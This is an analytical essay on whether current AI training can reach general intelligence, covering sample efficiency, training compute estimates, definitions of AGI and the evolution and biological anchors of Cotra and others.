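# Can current AI training yield general intelligence? The arguments from data, computation and evolution

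## What sample efficiency is and what the arguments try to settle

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It has become a main point in the dispute over whether current AI training can lead to general intelligence. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime, yet people still learn many new skills from far fewer examples. Some researchers infer that current training lacks something basic. Others expect more data and computation to compensate, citing scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. A third group thinks the comparison with people is unfair because evolution did much of a person's learning in advance.

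### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model processes a very large amount of text or other data. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned a lot of grammar, facts and computer code, but it still only predicts text and doesn't work well as an assistant.

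Developers then usually train the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before moving on to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes one such sequence in full. After pretraining, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, first on worked examples and then by RL. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs. Other developers follow a similar order. In November 2026 Elon Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was past pretraining and in the middle of RL, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*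 (2026).

A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still pick up a task from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in the rules of an invented notation, and the model will often apply them at once. It can't apply them in a later conversation unless someone supplies the text again.

Pretraining and RL are less distinct than their names suggest. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a way to produce data. Developers use computation to generate attempts until a checker finds good ones, then train the model to predict those, much as it learned to predict web text. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a right answer, which is why developers also pay human experts for demonstrations. Patel's description is slightly simplified, since common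 RL methods also make low-scoring attempts less likely. But it raises a problem for counting training data, because a count may or may not include the attempts the model itself wrote.

### The size of current training runs

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers compare training runs, and sometimes brains, by the number of FLOP they perform. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

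That rule must be adjusted for many of the largest models, which are mixtures of experts. These networks use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active per token, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). DeepSeek-AI reported 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two models. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is a little under 10²⁵ FLOP, before any RL.

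For many other models, the developer publishes too little for anyone to do this calculation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, then estimates the computation from the number of chips and the length of the training run, if it knows them. If it doesn't, it fits a curve of benchmark scores against computation for models whose computation it knows, and uses that curve to estimate the missing figure. When Epoch tested this second method on models whose computation was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

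As of September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI had been able to estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It was probably not the largest run so far. The two models at the top of Epoch's capability index in November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are both newer than Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch also finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Seventeen months of such growth after Grok 4 would give about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but this extrapolation is unreliable. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. These totals also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

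Parameter counts for closed models are even less reliable. Musk's figure for Grok 4.6 comes from a reply to a user on X, which ITHome's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reported while the model was still in training. Patel's figures for frontier models in general are round numbers from an essayist.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | Developer's report, DeepSeek-AI |
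| Parameters, Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion active) | Press report, ABC Money |
| Parameters, Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | Musk's statement, via ITHome |
| Parameters, frontier models generally | about 5 trillion | Rough guess, Patel |
| Training tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | Developer's report, DeepSeek-AI |
| Training tokens, frontier models generally | tens to hundreds of trillions | Rough guess, Patel |
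| FLOP, GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision estimate, Epoch AI |
| FLOP, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 10²⁵, pretraining only | Rule of thumb applied to the developer's figures |
| FLOP, Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate, Epoch AI |

Size also doesn't reliably predict ability. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

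### Why sample efficiency needs a starting point

Suppose an experienced programmer learns a new programming language from a manual of 15,000 words, about 20,000 tokens, and then writes a short working script. A trained model reads the same manual in its prompt and writes the same script. Each used about 20,000 tokens of new data, so by that measure they are equally efficient. If we instead count all the data each has ever taken in, the model has used 33 trillion tokens (the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus) and the person perhaps 200 million, based on Patel's rough count of the words someone hears and reads by adulthood. The model then looks about 165,000 times less efficient at the same task.

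Someone who has never written code would need more than the manual, and may need months of exercises. Her brain works on the same principles as the programmer's, but she has a different prior, meaning what a learner already assumes about the world before seeing the new data. A person's prior comes partly from inheritance and partly from lifetime learning, which is what an animal learns between birth and death. A model's prior depends on when it is measured. Before pretraining, it is little more than the design of the network. By the time the model reads a prompt, it also includes everything the model learned in training.

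The task matters just as much. If the goal is to maintain a large program over several months, the model may learn only part of what it needs from the manual, and its developers might have to add thousands of graded attempts. So a claim that people are some number of times more sample-efficient than models is incomplete without a prior, a task and a rule for what to count.

Patel grants for the sake of argument that pretraining might only be catching up with evolution, but answers that each new skill also takes an enormous amount of extra data. He says hundreds of experts per skill write example answers and scoring guides, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a programming language. This is a good reply to anyone who attributes the whole gap to evolution. But his evidence is largely about what developers buy, such as job advertisements for experts and the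 revenues of the firms that supply them. It shows how much data developers find worth paying for when they want a reliable product, which could be much more than the minimum a model needs.

### What counts as general intelligence

Most current definitions of general intelligence depend on breadth. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues, claimed that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence because it could solve novel tasks across mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In the same year, Morris and colleagues proposed levels that separate depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reviews both.

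*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in them. The paper scores an AI on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed, with each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both.

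The rival definition, which Patel adopts for his essay, equates intelligence with sample efficiency, or how little someone has to see of a field before they can work in it competently. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar to whoever attempts them, grew out of the same idea.

GPT-5 fares very differently when judged by breadth and by speed of learning. On breadth, it more than doubled GPT-4's score and got over halfway to the mark for general intelligence. On speed of learning, Patel is unsure that recent models have made much progress at all; he thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the training data. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published give him some support, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories. But GPT-5 also got seven out of ten for reasoning on the spot, where GPT-4 had got zero, and part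 of that test requires the candidate to infer an unstated rule from feedback. This is progress in learning if brief in-context learning counts, but not if the lesson must last.

The difference between the two definitions is clearer in the imaginary case of a system trained on a million examples of every kind of problem an educated adult can solve. It would pass the breadth test, but it might still be very bad at anything its makers had not foreseen. A healthy infant, by contrast, has almost no skills but a remarkable ability to acquire them.

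Under the breadth definition, whether a model qualifies as generally intelligent depends largely on how its abilities are scored. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a model must match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities, so a model that scores zero in one ability fails whatever its total. The paper also distinguishes the underlying theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed for other purposes, from the choice of tests and weights, which is specific to the AI version.

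It seems best to use "general intelligence" to mean breadth at the level of an educated adult, and to treat fast learning as a separate property. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can have that breadth without learning fast. It will need to learn fast if new tasks keep arising that nobody could have trained it for, but if most valuable tasks recur, a slow learner with an enormous training budget may still achieve the same breadth.

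### Upper bounds, lower bounds and existence proofs

Arguments from biology and from training data aim at conclusions of different strengths, and readers often take a weaker one for a stronger.

An upper bound on the computation needed for general intelligence is an amount that is surely enough. Evolution produced human brains, so a computer that could imitate all of evolution should be able to produce something as capable, provided the imitation is faithful and human intelligence was not a fluke. Evolution's total computation is one example of a biological anchor, a quantity taken from biology and used to estimate the computation needed to train a very capable AI. The operations a brain performs over a childhood are another, much smaller anchor. A correct upper bound can still be useless as a forecast, because engineers may find a method that needs only a tiny fraction of that computation.

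A lower bound, an amount below which no method will succeed, is much harder to establish. It is easy in some cases, such as reciting a million random digits, which nobody can do without having received a million digits' worth of information by inheritance or experience. No one has a comparable inventory of what a learner must receive to develop general intelligence, and the amount of data used to train existing models doesn't provide one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are only an upper bound on what its abilities require, because a better method might have needed fewer.

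The human brain is an existence proof that a physical system can reach general intelligence from one lifetime's experience plus whatever it inherits. This doesn't show how the brain does it, how much inheritance contributes, or whether the training methods of 2026 could do the same. One person may conclude that a much better algorithm remains to be found, and another that present methods are inadequate. Both could be right, but neither conclusion helps predict when AI might reach general intelligence.

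Showing that current training will yield general intelligence requires an upper bound on the data and computation that current methods need, low enough for developers to supply, while showing that it will not requires a lower bound that exceeds what they can supply. The example of the brain alone doesn't establish either bound.

### Search duration, data density and training signal

Counts of tokens or FLOP combine three quantities that can vary separately. Search duration is how many steps or generations an optimising process runs before it finds a capable system. Data density is how much useful information a given quantity of data carries. A page of a good textbook carries more than a page of random characters, even if both contain the same number of tokens. Training signal is how much information each piece of feedback carries about how the learner should change.

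The stages of model training differ sharply in how much feedback the model gets. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which step went wrong.

A process can make up for a weak signal by running longer, and denser data can shorten the search. So when a model trains on far more tokens than a child receives, there are several possible explanations. If the child's experience is denser than web text, the ratio of tokens overstates how much better the child learns, and a developer might respond with better data. If the child extracts more from each correction, better data will help less, and the developer would need to change the learning method. Evolution is an extreme case of a long search with a weak signal. It ran for billions of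 years, and its feedback on any one animal was little more than the number of descendants it left.

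## How much computation a rerun of evolution would take

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has arisen once, through evolution, which has no foresight. Several authors have inferred that engineers should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aircraft.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success suggests that intelligence is not an extremely hard problem, so human engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. This version needs a further premise about how good engineers are, and evolution can't supply it. In the other version, engineers imitate evolution on a computer:

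1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution.
3. A fast enough computer could repeat the relevant selection, by generating many candidate minds, testing them and breeding from the best.
4. So such a computer could produce human-level intelligence.

Only the second version yields a quantity of computation, and therefore an upper bound.

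### Cotra's estimate

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known attempt at a number. Her draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy asks how much computation would train a transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its six biological anchors, the evolution anchor, is the computation in all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. She multiplies three numbers:

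10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The time is counted from the split between animals and other complex organisms about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. The other two inputs describe nematodes, which are tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any moment. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so Cotra assigns each worm 10,000 FLOP per second.

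Cotra uses worms because small animals have probably been numerous throughout this history, while large-brained animals have become numerous only recently. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second in total, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, but for most of the past there were few people or none. The figure of 10⁴⁵ that sometimes appears in place of Cotra's total comes from a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, based on the Earth's energy supply.

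Cotra's total is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated. On her estimate, Grok 4's training took as much computation as about 50 seconds of animal evolution. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach Cotra's total in about another twenty years.

Cotra treats 10⁴¹ as the middle of a very wide distribution and says she did not investigate the inputs thoroughly. She thinks researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, but she doesn't lower the central figure for this, partly because her total may be too low. It omits whatever came before true neurons, and for the smallest ancestors, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

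### Which animals to count

The nematode population alone is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. A bigger question is whether a rerun would need so many worms. Suppose it could start from an animal as capable as the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived about six million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under ten million. Even if each individual had a modern human brain for all six million years, the total would be about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, some 50,000 times less than Cotra's estimate. But nobody knows how to build such an animal, so starting there only shifts most of the work to building it.

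Counting other animals can also raise the total. Shulman and Bostrom start from 10¹⁹ insects, give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, so simulating all of them for Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds would take 10⁴⁴ FLOP, a thousand times her figure. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overcount neurons, since many small insects have only a few thousand, but the result still casts doubt on treating 10⁴¹ as a safe maximum.

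The computation needed depends more on the level of detail simulated than on the number of animals. A model that realistically reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, and a more detailed one could take 10,000 times as much. A model of whole groups of neurons could take up to 1,000 times less than the first model.

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, which looks comparable to Cotra's number but is a rate per second, sustained for a year. As totals, the ends of the range are about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. (The lower end looks like a slip. Their stated inputs multiply to about 10³⁴ per second, which would make the lowest total 3 × 10⁴¹.)

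### The cost of an environment

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. But an animal's neural activity depends on what happens around it, so a rerun would also have to simulate bodies, food, predators and terrain. This is the most common of the main objections to Cotra's figure that Ahuja and Schmidt collected in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

The computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how much detail is required. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running the hardware behind one well-known simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

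However, those figures assume that all the animals share one modest simulated world. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed surroundings that took as much computation as a game of Minecraft, the rerun would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a blogger's estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom. Even that estimate assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which they think is far too low.

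Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving to work better for evolving intelligence than a close copy of nature, and to take much less computation. This seems likely. However, the argument was appealing because evolution had already shown the method to work, and no one has shown that a simpler, abstract world would produce general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt faced the same difficulty. They spent about fifteen hours trying to identify the least detailed world that would suffice, and stopped partly because the answer would depend on speculation about what evolution could have managed with, rather than on what it actually used.

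### What engineers could skip

Engineers trying to build intelligence could skip most of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so engineers do not have to reinvent the chemistry cells use to obtain energy. Much selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Selection also often worked against intelligence, because brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, and an animal likely to die young gains little from learning.

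Cotra adds that the size of animal populations depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence requires. An animal's number of offspring is also a noisy measure of how well its brain works, and a designed test could be much less noisy.

The savings in computation are probably large, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether they come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At the top of their range of estimates for the computation needed, a feasible rerun might require savings of about 30 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that engineers could save that much.

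Some evidence suggests that machine learning is already far more efficient than natural selection. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is less than Cotra's estimate for one second of animal evolution. She notes that if the two processes were equally efficient, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training took about as much computation as two seconds of evolution. These comparisons are loose, since a program can play a strategy game or write essays and still be unable to do things that a simple animal does easily, but this is unlikely to account for such a wide gap.

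A commenter on Erdil's post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* concludes that the anchor deserves no further attention because it fails to account for the success of deep learning. That's a good objection to treating 10⁴¹ as the amount of computation that AI will probably need. It doesn't undermine 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, because anyone who thinks the bound is loose would expect successes that take much less computation.

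### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil bases his estimate on the Earth's energy supply rather than on a count of animals. He treats the Earth as a computer that receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, nearly all of it from the Sun. Landauer's principle, a physical law, sets the minimum energy any device must use to erase one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, the Earth's supply would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year.

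Erdil then lowers the estimate because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems operate far above the physical minimum, most of the energy never contributes to evolution, and the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical minimum with the energy that people use. They divide the energy consumption of a human brain, or of a whole body, by the brain's FLOP per second, then divide the Earth's energy supply by the resulting energy per FLOP. People probably get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, so the result should still be an upper bound. The brain's efficiency gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and the body's gives 2 × 10⁴⁰, which are two to five times lower than Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are much lower, at about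 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

It is hard to see how Ahuja and Schmidt reached 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy supply, or 4 × 10³³ joules, would be enough for about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their figures must include further large deductions, presumably for sunlight that never powered a living thing, but the draft doesn't list them. The closeness to Cotra's 10⁴¹ is therefore weak confirmation. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as an unpolished draft after about two months of part-time effort, and they doubt that FLOP is a suitable unit for what evolution did. They also note that a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used, so an energy budget doesn't answer the objection about the environment.

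| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, animal nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, published range converted to a total | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Erdil, physical limits on computation | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds from human energy use | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

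### Whether Earth was lucky

All of these figures assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough, which is the second premise of the argument. If only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces human-level intelligence, a faithful rerun of the Earth's history would almost certainly fail. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. Because observers exist only where intelligence evolved (an observation selection effect), the fact that it evolved here may tell us very little about how likely it was.

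How little it tells us depends on which rule for reasoning about one's own existence is correct, and philosophers have not settled that. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand do, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of the people created knows this setup and finds that her room is among the first ten.

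Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone the coin toss creates. She was certain to get a low room number if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance of one if it landed tails, so she should be 100/101 confident of heads. If she also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, she should treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before she sees her room number, tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads. Her low room number favours heads by the same factor, so she ends up at even odds.

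For evolution, the two rules give very different results. With self-indication, a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, so our existence favours it over a universe in which evolving intelligence is extremely difficult by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The age of the Earth and the lack of visible aliens complicate the calculation, but Shulman and Bostrom find that the probability of extreme difficulty is still negligible. The second premise is then secure, but the rule makes it suspiciously easy to defend, since evidence that made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times more likely would barely change the result. The rule also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain that we live in one.

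If we assume only self-sampling, and our reference group is evolved intelligent beings, then everyone in the group will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether evolving it is easy or hard. Our existence is then not evidence for either view. The evidence has to come from features of life on Earth that we could have existed without.

### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

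Intelligence in other branches of life is evidence of this kind, since people could have existed on a planet without intelligent octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The crow family, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, includes toolmakers. One captive crow, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, perform comparably to great apes on several tests.

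So the path from a simple nervous system to complex learning can't have required extraordinary luck at every stage. But all of these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems themselves may have been very unlikely to arise. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had. Shulman lists the remaining possibilities in a set of slides: human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, the final step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

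The absence of a second species at the human level is weaker evidence that the final step is hard than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and all the other hominids are gone.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which will probably stay habitable for 5 or 6 billion in all. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that there was no reason in advance to expect these two timescales to be similar. If intelligence usually arose much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier. It therefore probably takes much longer on average, and we're among the rare exceptions.

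The economist Robin Hanson used similar reasoning to limit the number of hard steps, meaning steps whose expected time exceeds the planet's habitable period. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and each would normally take far longer. In the rare runs where every lock opens in time, the openings tend to be spread evenly over the hour, however much the locks differ in difficulty. With many locks, the last would usually open just before time ran out. On Earth, about a fifth of the habitable period remains. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and it falls with each additional step. Evolution on Earth could therefore have passed a handful of hard steps by luck, but probably not hundreds. The model also implies that probably at most one occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

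*We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes recent research that casts doubt on Carter's starting point, suggesting that the supposed hard steps were less improbable than Carter thought. On balance, Shulman and Bostrom find moderate support for the second premise under the self-sampling assumption and strong support under the self-indication assumption.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the worry that evolution ran on many planets and succeeded on only a few, in which case the Earth's total underestimates the computation a rerun would need. The correction for this luck may be smaller than the odds suggest. Erdil uses a model of Hanson's in which roughly one planet in 10²⁰ produces an expanding civilisation, after about six hard steps, and puts the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude.

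The correction can be this small because running evolution for longer helps more than running it on more planets. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing six hard steps grows with the sixth power of the time available. A single run 2,000 times longer would therefore be about 10²⁰ times more likely to succeed. Erdil also suggests that no correction may be necessary if everything relevant to general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, since hard steps in Hanson's model are typically hundreds of millions of years apart.

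### What the bound shows

If the bound holds, some finite amount of computation is enough for a blind search to find general intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. That would rule out the view that no amount of computation could substitute for such understanding. But 10⁴¹ is too uncertain to rely on as an upper bound. Simulating a detailed environment or realistic neurons could raise it by many orders of magnitude, and it might rise by a few more if evolution usually fails to produce intelligence on other planets. The bound also applies only to a search like evolution's, so we can't assume that a language model trained on text with the same amount of computation would succeed.

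The estimate also doesn't rule out that less computation would be enough, since evolution was under no pressure to minimize the computation it took to produce intelligence. Cotra's probabilities, which are personal judgments, reflect this. She gives about 80% to the view that some anchor with a lower computation requirement is closer to what 2020 methods would need, 10% to the evolution anchor, and 10% to a requirement larger than any of her anchors predict.

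Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, 10¹⁷ times less than all of evolution. In the evolution anchor, she assumes that an AI would need some ability that evolution selected for, such as sample-efficient learning, and that researchers would have to search for it about as inefficiently as natural selection did. On those assumptions, almost all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP would go to finding a good learner and very little to teaching it. A better search method or a lucky design could avoid most of that computation.

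## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and its record

In her report, Cotra forecasts the year in which a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. She estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then projects when developers will be able to pay for it. She gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the probability and most of the rest to estimates that start from a single human brain, so her forecast depends mainly on those.

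### Six anchors and a date

For the computation, Cotra gives each anchor a wide range of FLOP and a probability of being the right guide.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
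| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

The projection combines three trends, which Epoch AI summarised in 2022. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends multiply the computation that the largest training run can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.5 each year.

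Combining the two parts gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that one such training run would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

### How the neural-network anchors estimate data needs

Cotra assumes that a transformative model would perform about ten times as many FLOP per second as a brain, because engineers' designs are probably somewhat worse than nature's. She counts in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in a second, which for a reader is three or four words. The formula is:

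training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of samples

The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, so the horizon is about a second. If a model runs a company, the effects of a bad decision may take years to show. A million attempts at an hour-long task take 3,600 times as much computation as a million attempts at a one-second task, even if the model learns the same amount from each attempt.

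With Cotra's central values and a medium horizon, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the model performs 10¹⁶.
2. Existing networks perform somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra takes a value of about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little below the number of synapses in a brain.
3. The number of samples follows a scaling rule that she fitted to earlier models: 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8. For this model it comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or two samples per parameter.
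4. The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, per sample.
5. The product is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's published median is about seven times lower, presumably because she combined whole probability distributions rather than just their central values. A horizon of 32 seconds would lower the result to 2 × 10³², and a horizon of one year would raise it to 2 × 10³⁸, a millionfold difference.

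The calculation assumes a learner far less sample-efficient than a human. At the medium horizon, the model would train on about 650 billion years of experience.

Cotra also applied the formula to a much smaller model, one that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She gave it 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which puts it between a bee and a mouse, and a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why nobody had built such a model. (Her printed formula shows 10¹¹ parameters, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives her answer.) OpenAI used about that much computation to train GPT-4 three years later. This didn't test her estimate, because GPT-4 learned mostly by predicting text and not from hour-long episodes of picking up new games.

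The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, 7.5 × 10⁸, and a horizon of about five years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so if the genome anchor were right, the game-learning model should have cost under $3 million in 2020, and someone would probably have made it already.

### Why the horizon might be long or short

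Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from sample efficiency. She thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, was far less efficient and had improved little over decades of use. She therefore expected developers to rely on meta-learning, using gradient descent to find a model that has a faster learning process of its own. But finding out which of two models is better at learning a trade may require watching both learn it for months. Natural selection had a similar delay, since it acted on animals' learning abilities over whole generations.

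In-context learning is the closest thing to this in language models. In 2020 Cotra was unimpressed by GPT-3's in-context learning, which seemed limited to tasks a person could do in under a minute from the description alone.

There are also several ways to shorten the wait for feedback. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward steps that usually lead to good results, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. Long reasoning can be broken into short steps. The long-range part of a skill may also be simple enough to need few samples. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, and it still beat strong players because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre planning.

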